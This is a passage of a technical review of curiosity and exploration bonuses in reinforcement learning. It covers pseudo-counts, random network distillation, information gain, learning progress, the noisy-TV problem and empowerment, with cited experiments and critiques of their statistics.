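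Bellemare and colleagues tested this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count was almost zero when the chicken first reached the far side, then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings but stayed well below it. They also added the bonus to the game score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 trap-filled rooms and offers very few points. Most earlier agents scored close to zero, but an agent with the bonus learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 rooms consistently.

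*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which uses a neural network as the density model, points out that the theory of pseudo-counts requires the model to learn more slowly as it trains on more images. If each repeat of a familiar image changed the model as much as the last one did, the pseudo-count would never grow.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure novelty without a density model. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations and tries to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs:

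r = ‖predictor(s′) − target(s′)‖²

The predictor is accurate only for observations that resemble those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state, even though the target's numbers have no meaning. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros and added varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of it.

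The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training doesn't teach the predictor to copy the target perfectly on every possible input. If it did, the bonus would disappear even from states the agent has never seen.

Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction can be wrong. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the right answer may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find the best predictor. Only a lack of examples indicates novelty. RND rules out random answers, because the target always gives the same output for the same observation. It also lets a designer avoid a predictor that is too simple by giving it at least the target's capacity.

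Agents trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* with the bonus as their only reward consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run reached 21. In the best setting, four of the five runs achieved a best score of 6,700 points, although the score was never part of the agents' reward. They earned points along the way because an agent has to pick up keys to open doors and see new rooms. The agents explored more when bonuses after a "game over" still counted towards their return. If the return stops at that point, a dangerous jump can lose the agent all future bonuses, and it may become too cautious to try.

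When Burda and colleagues combined the bonus with the game score, agents reached a mean of 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm without the bonus reached 2,497, and average human players score 4,753.

### Prediction error

The simplest curiosity bonus comes from a forward model, a world model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The reward is the size of the model's prediction error. This bonus works poorly on raw images, where small, irrelevant details can account for most of the error.

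Deepak Pathak and colleagues addressed this in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) by predicting features of the image. A network φ, the encoder, reduces each observation to a short list of numbers. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive observations and guesses which action came between them. Its mistakes train the encoder to keep whatever helps identify the action. The forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward:

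r = ‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Leaves blowing in the background don't help the inverse model infer whether the agent turned left or right, so the encoder isn't trained to represent them. The forward model therefore never has to predict their movement, and the agent gets no bonus for watching them. But the encoder may also discard things that matter but that the agent can't affect immediately, such as an enemy approaching from a distance.

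A forward model can also predict the features of a fixed random network, like the target in RND, but its bonus responds to chance differently from RND's. The forward model has to predict the features of the next observation before it arrives, so its error cannot fall to zero if a coin toss decides what comes next. RND's error still can, because its predictor receives the observation whose features it has to reproduce.

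### Information gain

An agent can be wrong because it doesn't yet know how the world works, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, or because the outcome is random, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. More experience reduces only the first. Information gain is a curiosity bonus that aims to pay for the first alone. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs about the world after an observation and its beliefs before:

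r = KL( p(θ | history, new observation) ‖ p(θ | history) )

Here θ stands for the rules of the environment, such as the transition probabilities.

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely: a lamp always follows its switch, or it turns on and off at random. The agent flips the switch up and the lamp stays off. This could happen only if the lamp is random, so the agent's belief in that hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 1. The information gain is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. After that, the agent's beliefs never change, so its information gain is zero, even though it can predict the lamp correctly only half the time.

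Bellemare and colleagues connect information gain to visit counts. For a suitable mixture of density models, the information gain from a state is at most 1/N, where N is the pseudo-count. After 100 pseudo-visits, the gain is at most 0.01 nats, while the count bonus with β = 1 is still 0.1. They conclude that a bonus of 1/√N makes an agent explore at least as much as information gain does, and that Kolter and Ng's negative result applies to immediate information gain alone.

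The exact calculation requires a probability for every possible version of the world model. That is feasible for a table of transition counts, but a neural network has far too many weights. Approximate versions exist, but Hou, An and Du (2025) describe them in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* as computationally demanding and hard to scale to images. A substitute that needs less computation is to train several forward models from different random starting weights and reward the agent for the variance of their predictions. The models disagree where they have little data and should come to agree as data accumulates.

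If a lamp's brightness is 0 or 1 with equal probability, three models might at first predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which have a variance of 0.06. After many observations they might predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and the variance falls to 0.00007. Each model's squared error is still about 0.25, but an agent rewarded for the variance now gets almost no bonus from watching the lamp.

### Learning progress

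Learning progress rewards the fall in prediction error instead of its size. If the error on some event is eₙ before a new piece of experience and eₙ₊₁ after it, the reward is

r = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

A curiosity bonus can reward an agent for reducing its error. If its error on a puzzle falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.4, the agent earns 0.3 and then 0.1. It earns nothing from a puzzle it has mastered, a puzzle too hard for it to make any progress on, or a random lamp, where its error stays at 0.25. The reward thus favours problems of intermediate difficulty, in line with Berlyne's observations about novelty. Schmidhuber's agents of 1991 were based on this idea, and Oudeyer and his colleagues later developed it for robots. Belikov treats it as a form of information gain, with the fall in error as a simple approximation to the change in the agent's beliefs.

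The fall in prediction error is hard to measure. A program has to compare how well the old and new models predict the same event, and a single comparison can mislead when the outcome is partly random. The new model may do better only because the lamp happened to match its prediction this time.

### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose a maze contains a television whose screen turns bright (1) or dark (0) at random whenever the agent presses a button. The agent's only reward is the squared error of its forward model.

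1. At first, the model is bad at predicting everything. A new corridor might give an error of 0.8, so the agent has good reason to walk about.
2. With practice, the model learns the corridors and their error falls towards zero.
3. The best possible prediction for the television is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. The squared error stays at 0.25 however long the model trains.
4. Once the nearby corridors pay less than 0.25, pressing the button pays more than anything else within reach, and the policy learns to keep pressing it.

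The agent may keep watching the television even when there are unexplored rooms. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5. A new room ten steps away that gives a bonus of 0.8 per step for five steps is worth only about 1.1, plus a little for whatever comes after it.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the same difficulty can arise even in a world without randomness if the forward model is too simple or the agent can't see everything that affects the outcome.

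The signals should resist different kinds of noise. A coin's two outcomes soon become familiar, while each picture on a screen of static has probably never occurred before.

| Signal | Coin tossed many times | Static that never repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Exact visit count | Reward fades | Reward stays high |
| Pseudo-count or RND | Reward fades | Reward fades if the model learns to treat all static alike |
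| Prediction error | Reward stays high | Reward stays high |
| Information gain about the rules | Reward fades | Reward fades |
| Learning progress | Reward fades | Reward fades |

Burda and colleagues found a clear difference between RND and a bonus based on a forward model's prediction error in a version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. Agents with the forward-model bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, a random repeat decides which room the agent will see next, so the prediction error there can never disappear. These agents averaged 400 points, even though their reward also included the game score.

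### Why approximations confuse randomness with ignorance

Information gain and learning progress should resist both kinds of noise, but agents that use images can only approximate them. One common approximation measures how much an observation changes the agent's estimate of the world's current hidden state, when it should measure the change in the agent's beliefs about the world's rules. Belikov calculates that seeing which face of a fair die is up gives the agent ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, on every throw, although after the first few hundred throws it has almost nothing left to learn about the die. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) uses a reward of this form for an agent with a learned world model, because the usual calculation would require too many predictions.

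Even the exact calculation can favour places with random outcomes for a while, because probabilities take longer to learn than certainties. Consider an agent that estimates transition probabilities from counts and gives almost no weight to its initial guess. After one step along an ordinary corridor, it expects the same result next time and learns very little from further steps. On a patch of ice that sends it left or right with equal probability, ten slips might leave it with a count of five each way. The next slip raises its estimate for that direction from 0.5 to 0.545, an information gain of 0.006 bits. After fifty slips each way, the next one adds only about 0.00007 bits. The reward fades, but later than in the corridor. In a simulation that ran for 10,000 steps, Mantiuk and colleagues found that information gain still drew their agent to slippery ice.

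A bonus based on disagreement between several models has a similar delay. The models' predictions of noise converge only after each model has seen enough of it to learn the average. Until then, their predictions differ, and the bonus rewards the agent for observing the noise as if it could learn to predict it. The delay is longer for images, where the models have to learn the average of thousands of pixels.

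Features trained to predict actions fail when the agent causes the noise itself. If the agent has a remote control that switches a TV to a random picture, a sudden change of picture is good evidence that it pressed the button. The encoder therefore has to represent the screen, and the forward model then has to predict a random picture.

### Agents trained on curiosity alone

The *Large-Scale Study* is the largest early test of prediction error as the only reward. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, a juggling task, two-player *Pong* and two mazes. They withheld the score in almost all the experiments. They also withheld the signal that an episode has ended, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

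The researchers used the game score afterwards to evaluate what the agents had learned. Agents with features trained to predict actions did better than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features in 70%. (An appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period.) Forward models that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment.

In *Breakout*, the agent hits bricks with a ball, and each hit makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing all its lives returns the agent to the original wall, which it has seen many times. A curious agent therefore learns to keep the ball in play, which also earns points. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity raises the score in many games because their designers lead players through a series of new situations. The agent could do worse than random play where the score had little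 to do with exploring or where it explored badly, as in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*.

The *Mario* agent discovered 11 levels when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel. With curious agents on both sides, *Pong* rallies became so long that they reached a limit of the game emulator, and the background colours began to change at random. The Ant robot developed a movement that resembled walking. These results were striking in 2018 because no task reward had shaped the behaviour. But random play is a low standard for comparison, most results average only three runs, and the games were designed to be interesting to explore. The results show that curiosity can lead to competent play in such games, but they are weaker evidence about environments that were not designed for players.

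The researchers also moved the *Mario* agent to a new level, with curiosity still its only reward. Training on one level helped on another that looked similar. When the colours changed from day to night, the earlier training helped only if the agent used features trained to predict actions.

The games showed no clear sign of the noisy-TV problem, so the researchers built a test for it, a maze of nine rooms with a task reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents with the task reward alone never found that room, while most agents that also had the curiosity bonus learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The task reward probably helped those agents by giving them a reason to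 return to the goal, which an agent with curiosity alone would lack.

### A recent remedy based on learning progress

Hou and colleagues try to make learning progress practical for images with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). Besides the forward model, the agent trains a second network, the error model, to predict how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The reward is this expected old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale:

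r = expected log error of the old model − log error of the new model

Using an expected error makes the comparison depend less on chance. On static, the old and new models predict equally badly on average, so the rewards should average about zero, although a single reward can be positive or negative.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, an idealised version of the reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least proportional to it. This lower bound doesn't establish their claim that the reward rises steadily with information gain, because one experience could bring more information than another and still earn less reward.

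The simplest experiment with LPM uses images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always leads to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 leads to a picture of a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Another method, AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps. EDT, a novelty bonus based on how far a state is from those in the agent's recent memory, kept giving a larger reward for the random pictures.

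A harder test used a simulated car in a valley. The agents had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. They also had a few hidden task rewards as well as their bonus. The researchers divided all combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
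| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered states (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in action-predicting features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but without noise LPM explored less than four other methods, including EME, a novelty method not in the table. LPM's lead over disagreement among models in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results varied by about 15 percentage points across only five runs. The poor result for action-predicting features fits the remote-control argument, since the agent's own action set off the noise here too.

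Agents explored a maze of 2,176 states without a task reward. LPM visited the most states when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle produced a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, EDT visited the most (1,276). Hou and colleagues claim the highest coverage for LPM in all three conditions, but their figures support this only for the two noisy ones. The experiments are good evidence that learning progress can help against noise that researchers add deliberately. Natural noise may be harder to handle because it is often mixed with things an agent can learn.

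### What happens when the reward fades

All of these bonuses measure unfamiliarity or ignorance, which the agent removes as it collects them, so it has to learn from a reward that changes as it acts. By the time its policy has learned to reach a place, the forward model may have learned to predict what happens there, and the bonus may be gone. Burda and colleagues describe RND's bonuses as stepping stones that the agent must learn to follow before they disappear. When they ran more copies of the game at once, they limited the predictor's training data so that the bonus would not fade faster.

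Bonuses also shrink at different rates. Under a count bonus, the hundredth visit to a state gives a tenth of the reward of the first, but the total grows without limit and reaches about 18.6 after 100 visits. The total expected from information gain is limited by the agent's initial uncertainty. An agent that begins with 10 bits of uncertainty about the rules of its world can expect to gain at most 10 bits in its lifetime, assuming its initial beliefs are well calibrated.

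Some measures of novelty don't fade. Mantiuk and colleagues measure a state's novelty as the negative logarithm of its share of all visits. If an agent divides its time equally among 100 states, each state's share stays at 1%, and every visit gives a bonus of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, however long the agent runs. The agent keeps moving among the states to even out its visits, long after it has stopped finding anything new.

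Once a bonus has faded, the agent has no reason to repeat what it learned. The agents that played *Montezuma's Revenge* for RND's bonus alone earned their best scores when they interacted with objects such as keys. As those interactions became repetitive, the bonus for them shrank, and the agents' scores did not stay high.

A fading bonus can also lead an agent to use up something it will need later. The first level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, and the agent must open two doors at the end to finish. Opening a nearby door earns a bonus immediately, while the benefit of saving the key comes much later. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely saved enough keys, even with the game score as an additional reward. They concluded that RND handles the consequences of short-term decisions well, but not plans that span a whole level.

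A faded bonus can return if the agent reaches somewhere new. When Hou and colleagues ran LPM on the same game, the bonus declined as the agent grew familiar with the early rooms, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps when it entered a new area. The agent also received the game score, so the experiment doesn't show whether LPM alone would have kept it searching during the long period when the bonus was low.

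In practice the bonus seldom reaches exactly zero, and small remaining errors can come to dominate the agent's behavior. Many programs, including those in both studies by Burda and colleagues, keep the bonus on a steady scale by dividing it by a running estimate of its typical size. As all the bonuses shrink, this division enlarges whatever differences are left. Belikov warns of a similar effect when a program scores novelty relative to the latest batch of experience. Some episodes in a batch will always be more novel than others, so the agent can keep earning high rewards while it visits less and less of the world.

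## How do the signals change behaviour in the same environment?

An agent is in a room with three objects. One is a blank wall, which stays blank whatever the agent does. Another is a switch with four settings, which always moves to the setting the agent chooses. The third is a screen that shows one of 256 equally likely patterns after every action. Once the agent has learned how all three objects work, the signals have these values per action, leaving aside the agent's control over its own position:

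| Object | Mean surprise | Ideal information gain | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch with four settings | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Random screen | 8 bits | 0 | 0 |

Surprise here is −log₂ of the probability that the agent's world model assigned to what happened. Each pattern has a probability of 1/256, so it gives 8 bits of surprise however often the agent has seen it. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore stays at the screen. An agent rewarded for empowerment goes to the switch, where it can choose between four results. It only has to stand there if the reward is potential empowerment, but it has to keep changing the setting if the reward is effective empowerment. An agent rewarded for information gain has nothing left to learn, so it has no reason to prefer any of the objects.

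The agent rewarded for information gain takes a long time to reach that point. Suppose it starts by treating every possible set of probabilities as equally plausible. After it has tried each of the four settings about 100 times, another turn of the switch has an expected gain of about 0.018 bits. The expected gain from looking at the screen falls that low only after about 10,000 looks, so this agent also spends most of its early steps at the screen.

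The behaviour of a novelty-seeking agent depends on what it counts. If it counts only its own position, it divides its time equally between the three objects. If it counts what it sees and tries to see every observation equally often, it spends 98% of its time at the screen, because 256 of the room's 261 different observations are there.

### Lava and ice

Mantiuk and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a simulated grid with walls, lava and ice. Lava ends the episode, and ice moves the agent unpredictably. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It starts in the upper right corner and has to pass through a gap between walls and lava to get out. It can reach a larger area in the bottom right by a short route across the ice or a longer one over ordinary floor.

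The first experiments used a tabular agent, which knows its exact position and direction and counts the result of each action it takes. It uses these counts as a world model to plan for the highest discounted sum of future intrinsic rewards. Each version of the agent had a single intrinsic reward and ran five times for 10,000 steps.

The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states. It also died often, because it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and slipped into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed in its starting state and never died. The agent rewarded for the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid but avoided places once it had recognised them as uncontrollable. It discovered more states per death than the agent rewarded for information gain alone.

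This ratio of new states to deaths is a reasonable way to compare agents that explore, but it is undefined for an agent that never dies. It also treats one death as worth some number of new states, and a designer who could not accept any deaths would rank the agents differently.

The researchers then repeated the test with Dreamer, an agent that learns its world model from images instead of receiving a list of states. After a million steps, the empowerment version had explored all of the corner room but still hadn't passed through the gap. The agents with combined rewards again did fairly well, though their advantage was smaller than in the tabular test.

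To compute Dreamer's empowerment reward, Mantiuk and colleagues assumed that the agent chooses its actions uniformly at random, because finding the best distribution of actions would have taken too much computation. The reward is therefore the effective empowerment of a random policy rather than full empowerment, and it can undervalue a state where only a few actions matter.

### When the ranking reverses

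In a further experiment, Mantiuk and colleagues separated danger from randomness by building four kinds of grid. The grids either contained hazards that carried a penalty or were harmless, and either kept a fixed layout or had walls or balls that changed place at random. The researchers first trained a Dreamer agent in one grid on an intrinsic reward alone. They then moved it to a new grid of the same kind, replaced the intrinsic reward with a task reward and measured how well it performed.

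Novelty and information gain prepared agents best in the fixed grids, while empowerment did better in the random ones. The combined rewards generally matched or beat the separate signals in both kinds of grid.

The agents' movements during training suggest why the order reversed. In fixed grids, the empowerment agent settled in open areas away from walls and lava, where it could take many paths but learned little about the rest of the grid. Where obstacles moved at random, no place stayed open for long, so the agent had to keep moving to maintain its influence and gained broader experience than it had in the fixed grids.

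By contrast, the information-gain agent saw very varied images in the harmless random grids but rarely reached the goal, because it stayed near its starting point and watched the walls move. Its reward was the approximation that stays high wherever the current state is random, so the result is weak evidence about ideal information gain.

The novelty agent saw the least varied images and took the least varied actions. Dreamer represents each image with a code that it keeps learning during training, and small changes in the code made familiar places count as new. The agent could collect novelty rewards without going anywhere. The tabular agent cannot fail this way because its list of states never changes.

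### Is the comfort zone a property of empowerment?

Mantiuk and colleagues describe the empowerment agent as stuck in a "comfort zone". In the tabular test, two design choices made this result almost certain.

An agent's estimate of empowerment depends partly on what it assumes about states it hasn't explored. Before it has tried any action in a state, the tabular agent expects every action to lead to every state in the grid with equal probability. Its choice of action then makes no predicted difference, so the estimated empowerment is zero. A single try changes this, because the update rule then assigns a probability of about 99% to getting the same result again. Once the agent has tried its three actions in the starting state, it rates that state at nearly log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and the unexplored states at zero. If it had assumed instead that every untried action leads somewhere different,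 it would rate an unexplored state as highly as the starting state.

The other choice is the one-step horizon. Turning left, turning right and moving forward lead to three different states almost everywhere on the floor, even when the agent faces a wall, because trying to move forward then leaves its position and direction unchanged. Nearly all ordinary floor states therefore have the same empowerment of 1.58 bits, so even an agent that knew the whole grid would gain no empowerment by leaving the corner. With a longer horizon, a corner room behind a narrow gap would score lower than the large area in the bottom right.

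A simulation study by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea, in *Merits of curiosity*, separates the effect of ignorance from the effect of the signal. They wrote a program that generates environments of 100 states, with four rooms of 16 states each and corridors between them. A room can have one of four properties:

- A sink room has 50 extra one-way connections leading into it, so an agent easily falls back into it.
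- A source room has 50 extra one-way connections leading out, so an agent there has many places to go.
- In a stochastic room, an action sometimes takes the agent to a random neighbouring state.
- A neutral room has none of these features.

The researchers tested six signals over 2,000 steps in 50 generated examples of each of five types of environment. They measured how many states the agent had missed, how accurate its world model was and how evenly it had spread its visits. Agents seeking empowerment did poorly on all three measures. These agents too began with a uniform guess about unknown transitions, used a horizon of one step and avoided unfamiliar regions.

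Gruaz and colleagues then gave the agents the true transition probabilities of an environment with one room of each kind, which left them nothing to discover. The empowerment agents had spent most of their time in the sink room while they were learning, but with the true probabilities they spent most of it in the source room. They had therefore failed to go there earlier because they didn't know enough about the environment, not because they preferred to stay where they were. The informed agents still settled in one room instead of roaming, but they chose a better room.

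The same test is close to a working version of the room with the wall, the switch and the screen:

| Signal | What it did best while learning | Behaviour once the environment is known |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Spreading visits evenly | Visits all regions about equally |
| Surprise | Discovering states and learning transitions, close behind information gain | Stays mostly in the stochastic room |
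| Information gain | Discovering states and learning transitions | Acts at random |
| Empowerment | Nothing | Stays mostly in the source room |

All these agents planned with a world model of 100 distinct states, so the results may not carry over to agents that learn from images. Within that limit, the study is the clearest evidence that empowerment needs another source of knowledge about the environment. The study used many generated environments, so the result is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one map.

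### Empowerment as a bonus on a task reward

Researchers had discussed whether empowerment encourages exploration before these simulations, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) recounts. In 2010, Schmidhuber noted that implementations of empowerment assumed an accurate world model, and he suggested that maximising empowerment does not push an agent to improve its model. Salge and colleagues later speculated that it might, since an agent has to understand its environment to control it.

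Massari and colleagues tested the idea by adding a bonus to a sparse task reward. Their empowerment agent trains two networks to predict its next observation. Both networks receive the current observation, but only one of them is told which action the agent took. The bonus is the difference between their errors:

r = error without the action − error with the action

If the agent turns the four-way switch, knowing the action makes the prediction much better, so the bonus is large. At the random screen, knowing the action doesn't help, so the bonus should be about zero. The bonus estimates the one-step effective empowerment of the agent's current behaviour.

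For comparison, a "curious" agent received a bonus equal to the loss of a network that compresses each observation and then reconstructs it. This loss tends to be large for unfamiliar observations, so the bonus rewards novelty, despite the agent's name. A baseline agent received only the task reward.

The paper gives results for three grid worlds, though its abstract mentions four. In MultiRoom, the agent walks through three rooms to a goal. In DoorKey, it has to find a key and unlock a door on the way. In KeyCorridor, it fetches a key from behind one door, opens another and picks up a ball. The researchers trained each agent ten times per grid and recorded how many frames each run took for the average reward over eight episodes to reach 1. They counted a run that never succeeded as 10 million frames.

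| Grid | Task reward only | With novelty bonus | With empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| DoorKey | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| KeyCorridor | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

Massari and colleagues conclude that the empowerment and novelty bonuses seem to help to a similar extent, but the average results vary by environment. In MultiRoom, both bonuses helped greatly, and novelty was faster. In DoorKey, none of the differences was statistically significant. The baseline and empowerment agents each failed only in the third run, and when the researchers removed that run for all agents, the novelty agent was significantly faster than the other two. In KeyCorridor, the empowerment agent was the fastest, but only slightly faster than an agent with no bonus.

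The statistical tests also make the differences look more certain than they are. The researchers used one-sided tests, which check only whether one agent is faster than another, and chose the direction after looking at the learning curves. The empowerment agent's advantage over the baseline in KeyCorridor had a p-value of 0.041. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

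These results are compatible with the comfort zone. The agents also received a task reward, which gave them a reason to return to the goal after reaching it once. The empowerment bonus came from networks that were still learning, so it may have rewarded the agent partly for what the networks hadn't yet learned. MultiRoom still shows that an approximate empowerment bonus can lead an agent through closed doors to a reward it would otherwise seldom find. The bonus rewards actions with visible effects, such as opening a door.

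### Combining the signals

If an information-gain agent loses its motive once it knows its environment, and an empowerment agent needs that knowledge, a designer could use information gain first and empowerment second. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, did this with two agents in a simulated three-room apartment. A curious agent explored the apartment and trained a forward model, which the researchers then used to compute an empowerment agent's reward. The empowerment agent learned to position itself near the doors, where it had the most places to go.

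The curiosity bonus was a modified prediction error. It used the usual forward model and an extended model that also received the agent's next action as input. The bonus was the forward model's error minus α times the extended model's error. With α = 0, this is ordinary prediction error. A larger α favours places that are hard to predict but already somewhat familiar. It drew the agent towards the doors, where a small change in direction decides whether the agent passes through or hits the wall.

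The experiment is weaker evidence for curiosity than it first appears. When half of its actions were random, the best curious agent produced a model with a mean squared error of 0.87, compared with 0.67 for purely random movement. Magrans de Abril and Kanai point out that this comparison favours random movement because every episode began at a random place in the apartment. To beat random movement, they made 90% of the curious agent's actions random, which lowered the error to 0.55. The empowerment agent used a model trained in this way, so most of its knowledge came from random movement.

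The curiosity bonus mattered more when every episode began in the bottom room. Agents that moved purely at random from there reached the top room about 145 times in 150,000 episodes, far less often than the curious agents did at any value of α.

Mantiuk and colleagues combined information gain and empowerment in a single agent's reward, which they believe nobody had done before. They tried both the sum and the product. Once the agent has learned everything, information gain is zero. The sum then equals empowerment, so the agent settles at the switch, while the product is zero everywhere, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere. A designer might therefore choose the product to make an agent stop seeking control after it has explored, or the sum to make it keep its options open.

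The sum also depends on the relative scale of its parts. At the switch, empowerment is 2 bits on every step. An unexplored corridor might offer 1 bit of information gain on each of ten steps, and no empowerment until the agent knows it. An agent that weights the two signals equally and looks only ten steps ahead stays at the switch, because the total there is 20 bits and the corridor's is 10. If information gain had three times as much weight, the corridor's total would be 30 and the agent would enter it.

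*Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (2021) avoids the choice of weights by rewarding improvements in the agent's estimate of its own empowerment. In the room with three objects, suppose the agent first expects to have no control over anything. Learning how the switch works raises its estimate there from 0 to 2 bits. Learning about the wall or the screen leaves the estimate at zero, so only the switch gives a reward. In simple grid worlds, an agent with this reward still tried to explore the whole environment, but it concentrated on places where it seemed to have more influence and avoided traps and random areas.

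An empowerment-gain reward, like a curiosity bonus, fades as the agent's estimate of its empowerment becomes accurate. It therefore suits an agent that should find out what it can do, but it doesn't give the agent a lasting reason to remain in control. The agent could also fail to learn useful things that it can't influence, such as when a door opens by itself.

Gruaz and colleagues found a different pair, novelty and information gain, more useful for exploration. An equal mixture of the two came close to the best result on all three of their measures in every type of environment. Information gain made the agent try unfamiliar actions, and novelty kept it from neglecting places it had already understood. They did not test a mixture with empowerment, and none of their measures scores an agent on how much control it has, so the study does not show which pair would be better for an agent that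 later has to act.

### Scoring behaviour after the fact

Training an agent on each signal is slow, and a run may fail because of the learning algorithm rather than the signal. Researchers can instead record how agents or people behave, then calculate how much of each signal that behaviour would have produced.

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared agents in three Atari games and a wood-collecting task in *Minecraft*. They recorded seven agents in each Atari game and five in *Minecraft*, for a total of 26 combinations of agent and environment and 2.1 billion steps. Some agents had learned from the game score, some from RND or from prediction error in action-predicting features, and some from the score plus a bonus. One agent acted at random, and another did nothing.

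The researchers shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness to make the calculation possible, and treated each distinct result as a state. They computed three signals over each agent's whole life. Input entropy measures novelty by how evenly an agent spread its experience over many images. They calculated information gain from the transitions the agent had seen, and used the effective, one-step version of empowerment. They also measured each agent's similarity to human players by dividing the number of images both had seen by the number either had seen.

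| Signal | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game score |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The game score had a correlation of 0.67 with similarity to human behaviour. Matusch and colleagues therefore recommend intrinsic signals over task rewards for building agents that behave like people.

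The do-nothing agent accounts for much of this pattern. It scored zero or close to zero on almost everything, including human similarity, and a single point far from the others can create a strong correlation. The published values for the Atari games make it possible to repeat the calculation without that agent:

| Game | Entropy and human similarity, all agents | Without the do-nothing agent | Empowerment and human similarity, all agents | Without the do-nothing agent |
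|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| *Seaquest* | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.44 | −0.74 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.56 | −0.45 |

Only six agents are left in each game, so none of the new figures is reliable. They do show, however, that the data can't support a general link between empowerment and humanlike play. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the agent trained only on the score had the highest empowerment and the lowest human similarity of the agents that acted. The evidence for a link between entropy and humanlike play is stronger in two of the games.

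The estimates also depend on choices that have little to do with behaviour. Matusch and colleagues compared four ways of calculating information gain. Three correlated with human similarity at 0.79 to 0.84, but the most standard one, which uses the full count of every transition, correlated at −0.36. They chose a version that counts each transition once, arguing that the games are nearly deterministic and a repeated observation teaches an agent little. The argument is sensible, but they chose this version after finding that it worked better.

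Effective empowerment can also be high for an agent that isn't trying to control anything. In *Breakout*, the random agent had the highest empowerment because almost every action moves the paddle and it uses all its actions. In *Minecraft*, the random agent had the highest input entropy because turning the camera at random produces many different images.

The most useful result may be that input entropy and information gain were strongly correlated (0.95), while empowerment was less correlated with either (0.66 with entropy and 0.55 with information gain). This fits the simulations, in which novelty and information gain both led to wide exploration and empowerment led to different behaviour.

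### Human players

Researchers have used the same method to study what people look for when they explore games without being told what to achieve. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Brändle and colleagues (2023) of *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements to create new ones. Adults preferred to create elements that allowed more reactions later. Brändle and colleagues interpreted this as seeking empowerment, since an element that reacts with ten others gives the player more possible results than one that reacts with none.

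Players may also choose elements with many reactions because they enjoy succeeding. Holding such elements makes them succeed more often. *Leveling up fun*, a study of enjoyment in video games, found that learning progress influenced how long people kept playing, but its data on *Super Mario Maker* suggested that players might also prefer success for its own sake. An experiment to separate these motives would need elements that open up many reactions but seldom work when first tried.

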